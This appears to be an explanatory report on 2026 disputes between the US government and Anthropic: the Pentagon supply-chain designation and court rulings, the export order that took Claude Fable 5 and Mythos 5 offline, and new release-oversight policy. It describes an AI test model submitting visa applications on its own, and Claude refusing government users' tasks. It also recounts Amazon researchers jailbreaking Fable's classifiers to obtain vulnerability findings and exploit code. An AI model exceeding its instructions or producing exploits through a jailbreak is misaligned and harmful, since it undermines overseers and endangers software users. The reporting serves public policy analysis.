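Lin held separately that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. She relied on a ruling from nine days earlier, in which the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon owed such notice to Hesai, which it had labelled a "Chinese military company".

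A hearing could have corrected a basic mistake Michael made in his memo, where he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government's lawyers didn't contest this and argued instead that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version.

On the statute, Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary, and that a supplier openly insisting on contract terms doesn't fit that description. She also found procedural failures:

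- Hegseth asserted that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one.
- Michael wrote the risk assessment while he was negotiating the contract. The department's own regulations still assign that job to the Pentagon's intelligence chief, although the statute no longer does.

Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier, a right Anthropic had never disputed.

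### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under section 4713. Challenges under that statute go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed a second case there on the same day as the first.

In April, a three-judge panel refused to suspend the designation while reviewing it. The United States was at war with Iran, and the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a conflict, according to Clearinghouse's case history of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

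On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit panel upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that use of Claude by the department or its contractors posed a national-security risk covered by the statute.

The majority looked at the model's behaviour as well as the contract. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once prevented it from doing tasks that government users requested, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation already under way.

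On free speech, the judges found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's support for AI regulation. They also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. That chance came after the decision because the Pentagon had used the statute's urgent procedure. Anthropic received the decision on reconsideration in June, about three months after the exclusion took effect.

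Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the statute doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her reading of section 4713 is close to Lin's reading of section 3252.

### How both rulings can stand

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
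|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Other measures reviewed | President's ban; Hegseth's order to contractors | None |
| Free speech | Unlawful retaliation | No retaliation |
| Notice | Inadequate | Adequate |
| Result | Designation and other measures blocked | Designation upheld |

The two courts reviewed different decisions under different laws, and neither has authority over the other. After Lin's ruling, the government told the D.C. Circuit that the designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

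The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. Section 4713 covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product's operation. A supplier that trains its model to refuse certain requests fits that language more easily than it fits section 3252, which concerns an adversary subverting a system.

The two courts also disagreed about free speech, and the statutes don't explain why. Looking at the same dispute, Lin concluded that officials were punishing criticism, while the majority in Washington concluded that they were reacting to a failed negotiation. The evidence for Lin's conclusion is stronger for the public posts and the ban on unrelated business, which did nothing to protect military systems. The majority's explanation is more plausible for the narrower exclusion, since the Pentagon did want the contract term. Even so, Michael's memo listed Anthropic's conduct in the press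 among its reasons.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favour of the executive. The government can also appeal Lin's decision, and Weinger's *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that it was expected to.

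In the meantime, contractors may go further than the surviving designation requires. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise them to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that does both military and civilian work may find it simpler to use one AI supplier for everything than to keep Claude out of only its military work.

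### Can a military depend on a supplier that sets limits?

The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander needs to know before an operation that the software will work. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. Anthropic can't switch off an installed model, but it can train a model to refuse, and testers may not find every situation in which the model would refuse.

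The contract created a similar worry. Michael said under oath that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An officer can't wait for a supplier's permission during an attack. The Pentagon said it planned neither of the prohibited uses, but it didn't want a private company to decide which uses were allowed.

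Ending Anthropic's contract wouldn't fully solve this problem, because other contractors might have built Claude into the systems they sell to the military. This is the strongest reason for a designation, although Lin found no mention of it in Michael's memo. She also noted that ordinary procurement rules already restrict risky subcontractors.

Anthropic's best reply is that a customer can plan around a limit it has been told about. A military that knows a supplier's terms can refuse them, test the product and buy something else for the prohibited uses. Sabotage is dangerous because the customer doesn't know about it. Anthropic also offered contract wording to settle the question of control, which said the licence gave the company no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, according to testimony quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*.

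There is little evidence of actual failures. Lin discussed one case, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model rather than the government version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. In the military dispute, an Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude while talking to another vendor, but the company did nothing to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

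If the Pentagon can't accept the terms, the reliability argument gives it a good reason to keep Claude out of weapons and command systems. The argument also gives some support to excluding Claude from contractors' military work, but none to ordering a cloud company to stop renting servers to Anthropic or a housing agency to stop using Claude.

### The argument about China

Each side claimed that its position would help the United States compete. Michael told CBS News in late February that the military had to prepare for what China was doing, and that it wouldn't promise a company in writing to give up ways of defending the country. On this view, a limit on autonomous weapons restricts the American military while China develops them freely.

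In his statement of 26 February, Amodei presented Anthropic as an ally in the rivalry with China. He wrote that the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off customers linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and that it had argued for strong export controls on chips. Employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google warned in a brief supporting Anthropic that punishing a leading American developer would damage the country's competitiveness in AI.

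The government acted as if it could not easily do without Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work, and White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency began deploying Mythos at about the same time. The agency is part of the Pentagon, which was then removing Claude from its systems.

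## How did an export-control letter take two AI models offline?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Most customers got Fable back on 1 July. By then Anthropic had added a new safeguard and promised the government early access to future models. The one customer known to have sued dropped its case, so the court never ruled on whether the order was lawful.

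### One model in two versions

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

Anthropic says the model is better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. To keep the public from misusing that skill, it added classifiers to Fable, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set them to also block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic argued that a minor jailbreak, or trick for getting past the safeguards, would then unblock only low-risk requests, and an attacker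 would need a much better one to reach the dangerous abilities. The company warned at launch that it probably couldn't make any model resist every jailbreak.

Officials already distrusted Anthropic over an earlier Mythos model, which it had offered to a growing list of organisations that spring. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One addition was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House threatened Anthropic with export controls over such a case about two weeks before the June order. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had cut off the telecoms company without any such threat.

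The National Security Agency was also pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the June order was partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had used Mythos.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told first White House officials and then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the risk of cyberattacks on the financial system. At least five other companies called senior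 officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

*Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reported that Bessent met with the White House chief of staff and the national cyber director on Friday to discuss the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic kept them running and argued its case by phone. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

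Lutnick required an "individually-validated license" for any export or transfer of the models, including a deemed export inside the United States, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He didn't describe the jailbreak. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of the problem.

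The order left American citizens and permanent residents free to use the models, but Anthropic had no quick way to separate them from everyone else. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that people sign up with an email address and can disguise their location with cheap software. Blocking foreign countries wouldn't have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

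Business customers made the problem harder. An American company might have built Fable into an internal tool that automatically passes foreign employees' requests to the model, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* urged companies to check for this. Anthropic could have asked its customers to screen their own users, but the order took effect immediately. A complete shutdown also made the order harder for Americans to ignore, and Reddie (2026) suggests in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that it may have served a political purpose.

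### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday and met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. This gave more than 100 American companies and federal agencies access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The controls on Fable stayed in place. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

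The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, in over 99% of cases, blocks the technique Amazon found. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8, so programmers who had nothing to do with the dispute got a less useful product.

Anthropic also published four commitments:

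- **Early access:** Government evaluators can test models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before broad release.
- **Warnings:** Anthropic will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- **Staff and compute:** It will set up teams to work on shared government priorities and give the government computing power for testing and research.
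- **A common standard:** It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

It is hard to tell how much of this resulted from government pressure. Anthropic had shared models with officials for nearly two years and described the commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals. But in his letter of 26 June, Lutnick recorded a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these models. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had argued that officials should be able to block a release only through a fair process set out in statute, but it was now cooperating on releases without one. After the controls ended, it was still coordinating with the government over which other organisations could have Mythos.

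### Did Anthropic refuse to fix a dangerous flaw?

Most accounts of the negotiations come from unnamed people with a stake in the outcome. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's version publicly. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Bessent told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision.

| In dispute | Officials and people close to them | Anthropic and people close to it |
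|---|---|---|
| The release | Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released Fable anyway | The government tested Fable beforehand and approved its release |
| The warning | Officials spent hours asking for cooperation and used export controls as a last resort | The first warning was a call with a 90-minute deadline and no details |
| The response | Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | The company never refused to resolve the issue |
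| The flaw | It could make a cyber weapon usable | It was narrow, and weaker models could do the same |

Both versions of the warning may be roughly right. More than four hours passed between the 1 p.m. call and the letter, enough time for a long argument that began with a short deadline.

Officials are also right that Anthropic wouldn't withdraw Fable voluntarily. The model was still running hours after the deadline, and the company argued publicly that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The evidence that it refused to fix the flaw is weaker. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic at first said "we're not going to do anything", but a source close to the company denied that it had refused.

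The evidence about the flaw itself favours Anthropic. When Anthropic tested eight other models, three less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities as Fable, and all eight could produce the same exploit code. One of the eight was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer, so withholding this ability from foreigners would not have kept it from China. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at the company's request, also found the government's response disproportionate. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also describes the abilities in the report as nothing new.

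In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, denied at a House hearing that the order "was based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had made its own assessment, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office within the Commerce Department. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. CAISI could have held that view and still considered the model too risky, but then Commerce would have acted for reasons other than poor safeguards.

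The government had a better argument than the one about Amazon's findings. A weakness in Fable's safeguards mattered more than the same weakness in another model, because Fable's safeguards were holding back greater hacking abilities. Someone who had found a small gap might find a larger one, and Anthropic expected someone to eventually find a jailbreak that worked broadly. However, this is an argument against releasing Fable at all. A filter aimed at one technique doesn't remove that risk, yet the government let Fable return with one.

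### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on a statute, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), and a regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The statute lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software plausibly qualifies. An export-control expert told Freifeld and Shepardson that the department had never used this power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

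The main difficulty is procedural. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had first gone through the interagency and public notice process in § 4817(b)(2)(B). Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review, and that an "is informed" letter didn't need one. That may be true of such letters in general, but this statute may still require review and notice before the department treats something as an emerging technology. The government could reply that public notice takes months, which is too slow for a dangerous model already on the market.

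The regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown finds some factual basis for that risk, given the models' reported hacking abilities. But it finds no precedent for using the regulation to control access by every foreigner in the world.

The best argument for such a wide order is that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from anywhere, so a control limited to China would be easy to evade. This might justify covering anonymous users in friendly countries, but it is a much weaker reason to cover Anthropic's own foreign engineers, whose identities the company knows. Lutnick exempted those engineers from the Mythos restriction two weeks later.

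Both grounds also require the model to be something that export law covers. The law defines "technology" as information necessary for developing, producing or using some other item, and Lutnick didn't identify any such item. In June the control list still had the AI Diffusion Rule's entry for model weights, though BIS had stopped enforcing it. Even that entry covered only the weights, which Fable's users never received.

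### Does answering a prompt export a model?

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein separates three things the government might want to control: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model.

Export law applies most clearly to a model's weights, because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic keeps the weights on its own servers, so controlling them would affect its foreign employees and almost none of its customers. So the government's legal case was strongest for restricting those employees' access, although the security worry was about outside users.

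Access is harder to fit into the law. For a foreigner inside the United States, the question is whether Anthropic "releases" technology by answering a prompt. The user gets text back but doesn't see the weights, the source code or the model's design. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it a "considerable stretch" to treat this as a release. It cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. BIS had also issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026.

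When a user is abroad, the government doesn't need to show a deemed export, but it still has to show that something controlled left the country. The model weights stayed in the country, and only "access to capability," as Reddie puts it, crosses the border.

One way around this is to treat the model's answers as the export. If Fable wrote working attack code, that code might count as information necessary for a controlled cyber weapon, and Anthropic would clearly have delivered it to the user. Rozenshtein thinks the regulations arguably cover such answers. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's letter named the models, not particular answers, most of which didn't exist yet. A control on dangerous answers would also have been easier to obey, because Anthropic could have tried to filter them out for everyone without asking about nationality, which is roughly how the dispute ended.

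The government could also argue that enough access to a model eventually transfers part of the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This argument is awkward for Anthropic, which has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of copying its models this way.

The Harvard essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. A skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct source code from object code, but § 734.13(a)(2) of the export regulations still excludes object code from the definition of a deemed export. The essay argues that access to a model likewise shouldn't count as a release just because someone could use that access to distill the model.

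This is a good argument about foreigners inside the United States, but the exclusion applies only to deemed exports, and sending object code abroad can still be an export. The analogy also weakens if distilling a model is much easier than reverse engineering a program. Still, distillation takes a very large number of questions, so the risk of it could justify limits on bulk use, but hardly a ban on a single question from a user in Toronto.

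The Harvard essay offers Anthropic another defence, an exception for software that a company has already distributed widely. This defence fits poorly with the argument about release, because if Fable's users never receive the model, it is hard to argue that Anthropic has distributed it to them.

Congress has also shown some doubt about the government's power. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote use of American technology. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this authority. That reading is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency may already have.

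Rozenshtein called the order's legal basis "facially plausible", but he too thought it "far from clear" that remote use is an export. He was contrasting the order with the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, which he considered legally dubious, and he wrote the day before Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter. The letter covered the models as a whole and every foreign user, the version of the order he found hardest to justify. Charlie Bullock, who saw no clear winner in the dispute over the Defense Production Act, told Herrera and Nolan that this order was on "very shaky legal ground".

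### A lawsuit that ended before a ruling

Legion LegalTech, one of Anthropic's customers, sued over the letter on 23 June in federal court in Washington. Anthropic itself didn't sue. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a temporary block in the meantime.

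According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes. It also argued that a model's answers are informational materials, which the emergency-powers statute protects. It described mostly competitive harm, saying that AI was advancing so quickly that a company couldn't catch up after a suspension.

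Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (quoted in Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

The case shows that such an order is hard to test in court, because the government can lift it before a judge rules and the developer has good reasons not to sue. Anthropic, for example, needed the department's agreement to bring its models back online, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

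### Why did the order cover only Anthropic?

An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were less dangerous than Mythos, and that any model that reached its level would have to go through the administration. This explanation makes sense if the government was worried about what Fable could do without its safeguards. It makes less sense if the worry was the behaviour in Amazon's report, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could match. OpenAI was also under pressure that month, when the government reviewed one of its new models, but only Anthropic received this kind of order.

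Critics suspected that the order stemmed from a grudge against the company, which the Pentagon had blacklisted about three months earlier. Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right. The R Street Institute called it a selective use of export controls on a "disfavored firm" and noted that an executive order signed ten days earlier had ruled out mandatory licensing of frontier models. Sacks and a White House official denied any link to the Pentagon dispute.

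The reporting suggests that personal distrust played a part, even if revenge didn't. One official complained to Axios that "they screwed us", and a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company and the White House spoke different languages. The same source suggested that a change of attitude might be part of the solution. That is a worrying basis for a national-security order, because a company can't know in advance what attitude officials will accept.

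Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or an extreme form of security policy. He also found it absurd to sell advanced chips to China while barring Britons from American models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, made a similar complaint about the chip sales and blamed "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

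Some people thought Anthropic had invited the order. It had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release and then sold a restricted version to the public. The security researcher Peter Girnus, whom Kahn quotes, wrote that a company that describes its product "as a munition in every press release" should expect a government to believe it eventually. Girnus's point explains why officials took the threat seriously, but it doesn't show that the jailbreak was serious. Amodei had also argued that month that the government should have the power to block dangerous models, though with independent assessment and protection against political favouritism.

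Officials have since described the order as a tool they could use again. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't share their models voluntarily. In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, also argued that export controls could restrain AI developers (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). One person familiar with the June order described its effect to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime".

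### Amazon as investor, supplier and competitor

Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and plans to put in up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. It also rents computing power to Anthropic, sells Claude through its cloud service, and develops AI models that compete with Claude.

Amazon could gain from a rival's trouble, but as an investor and reseller it also stood to lose from a shutdown shortly before Anthropic's planned share sale. There is no good evidence that Amazon wanted the order. It reported the flaw to Anthropic first, and Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about every company's frontier models.

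People familiar with Amazon disagree about how the subject came up. Two told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned it during a call arranged for another purpose, while one told Cai and Haslett that Amazon was answering a request from the administration for feedback. If the government asked, it was using a developer's supplier as a source of information about the developer. Amazon said publicly that governments often seek its advice on security risks, which is consistent with the second account.

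Amazon's several roles probably made its warning more persuasive. Sacks called the report's source a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government, and an investor seems unlikely to exaggerate a flaw in a company it partly owns. Anthropic had to work out for itself which report the government was relying on.

Amazon will also influence how people judge future jailbreaks, because Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. All three companies supply Anthropic with computing power and compete with it. One of the four proposed criteria is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what other tools can already do, and Amazon's own finding would score low on it.

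## Who decides when a new frontier model is released and who may use it?

No American law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. During 2026, however, officials gained a lot of influence over when they see a new model and which organisations can use it early, mostly through requests that developers were formally free to refuse. In June, an export-control letter took two of Anthropic's models offline, which gave other developers a strong reason to comply.

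### The executive order of 2 June

Some developers were giving the government early access to their models before the president signed an order about it. Anthropic had done so for nearly two years. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, evaluate their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

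President Trump planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but cancelled the event. He told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI czar David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The version he signed on 2 June cut the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

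The text of the order is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gives agencies 60 days to set up two things. One is a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The other is a voluntary framework under which developers can:

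- ask whether a model they are still developing meets that threshold;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to select those partners.

The 30 days come before a limited release to partners, not before the public release. Trump set no limit on how long access could then be restricted to those partners, so a developer that cooperates fully could wait much longer than a month to sell to everyone.

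In section 3(c) of the order, Trump denied that the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This denial covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore send its letter to Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the wording of the order. Section 5 also gives companies no right to enforce the order in court. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, called the June letter a de facto ban in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*.

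Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, a legal analysis based only on the order's text, warns that taking part in the review may be close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that stays out risks national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

### Who chooses the first users

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Mythos model for cybersecurity work, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which organisations got access to new models from both companies. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) links the change to a government programme called Gold Eagle. OpenAI had also agreed to limit access to GPT-5.6 and let officials screen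 its users.

The White House replied that participation was voluntary. This is consistent with CNBC's report, since a company can agree to a list it would not have chosen itself. Officials may also be right that they don't approve releases in a legal sense, but an organisation still needs the government's approval in practice if the developer won't release a model to it without the government's agreement.

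The change was more gradual than the July report suggests. The administration had already approved 111 organisations for Mythos in the spring, and in June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick limited the model's partial return to a list of approved users. The June order and the arrangement CNBC reported both extended this practice beyond one company. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* notes that the order's 60-day deadline for designing the voluntary framework ran until 1 August. Officials were therefore choosing users before the framework was due.

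There is a reasonable case for letting officials help choose who gets early access, because they may have intelligence about which companies a foreign government has penetrated, and a developer usually can't get it. This was the issue with the South Korean telecoms company that had access to Mythos. But Trump's order contains no criteria for choosing partners and no appeal for an organisation that officials leave out. Early access is valuable because a bank, for example, can use the best model to find and repair flaws in its software before attackers get a similar tool. Officials could give that advantage to friendly companies, and outsiders would find it hard to tell.

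### A clearinghouse for software flaws

A model that finds thousands of software flaws creates a practical problem even when defenders use it. Several organisations may search the same program, report the same flaw and overwhelm the few people who can fix it. Someone also has to decide which repairs are most urgent.

In section 2(d) of the June order, Trump gave the Treasury Department 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse has four jobs:

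1. Coordinate searches for flaws so that participants don't get in each other's way.
2. Find flaws and confirm that they are real.
3. Decide which ones participants should fix first.
4. Coordinate the distribution of the fixes, or patches.

The clearinghouse can't block a model, but if it is still working through serious flaws that a new model found, officials can ask the developer to delay the release until the patches are out. Unpatched flaws are a better reason for a delay than a general worry about the model's abilities, because patching them is a task that somebody can finish.

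It also concentrates sensitive information. A list of confirmed but unpatched flaws would be very useful to an attacker, and the NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones. Trump's order doesn't cover whether the agency may keep a flaw secret for its own use. A developer that shares the flaws its model finds has to trust the government to fix them.

### The Super Intelligence Force

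In the autumn the administration shifted its focus from individual models to how AI companies conduct themselves. On 29 September Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). They made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". At the launch, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

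Days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic over military use, is a vice chair. The other two leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025, and Scott Kupor, who became head of the government's personnel office that year. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

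The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle the technology. Its members also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists these as threats to computer networks and vital infrastructure; biological threats and technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The June order had defined covered models by their hacking abilities alone, so the advisers' report could give officials grounds to ask for early access to many more models.

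The members discussed no new laws or rules at that first meeting, according to a White House account reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force's influence comes from its members. Bessent's department runs financial sanctions, and Michael's is a very large customer for AI. The Commerce Department still handles export licensing.

Michael's job includes building a system for developers to report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems early. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. During the week of the meeting, the four leaders warned AI companies that they would not accept late reports, weak fixes or "a failure to take responsibility".

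The technical guidance issued that month has a gentler tone. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, the ninth of which is to notify the government. The agencies define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. They also describe near-misses, which could reveal weak safeguards before harm occurs.

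An outsider's jailbreak doesn't fit that definition well, because the agencies exclude actions that an "adversarial source" directs. The flaw that led to the June letter probably wouldn't have counted as a control incident, but Michael's planned reporting system is meant to cover jailbreaks. A developer that follows only the published guidance could therefore still be accused of reporting late.

Prompt reports would help officials and other developers, but they could also lead to a shutdown. A warning from Amazon about a jailbreak started the process that took Fable offline. That risk gives companies a reason to investigate slowly or describe problems mildly. Aviation authorities reduce this problem by giving pilots limited protection from penalties when they report their own mistakes. AI developers would probably report earlier if they had similar protection.

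In November the Justice Department set up its own AI task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement. The task force is also the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). This connects the officials who will receive incident reports more closely to those who can bring cases. BIS dropped its control on model weights the same month, so a new export order against a developer would probably again be a letter to that company.

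### Why developers agree to voluntary requests

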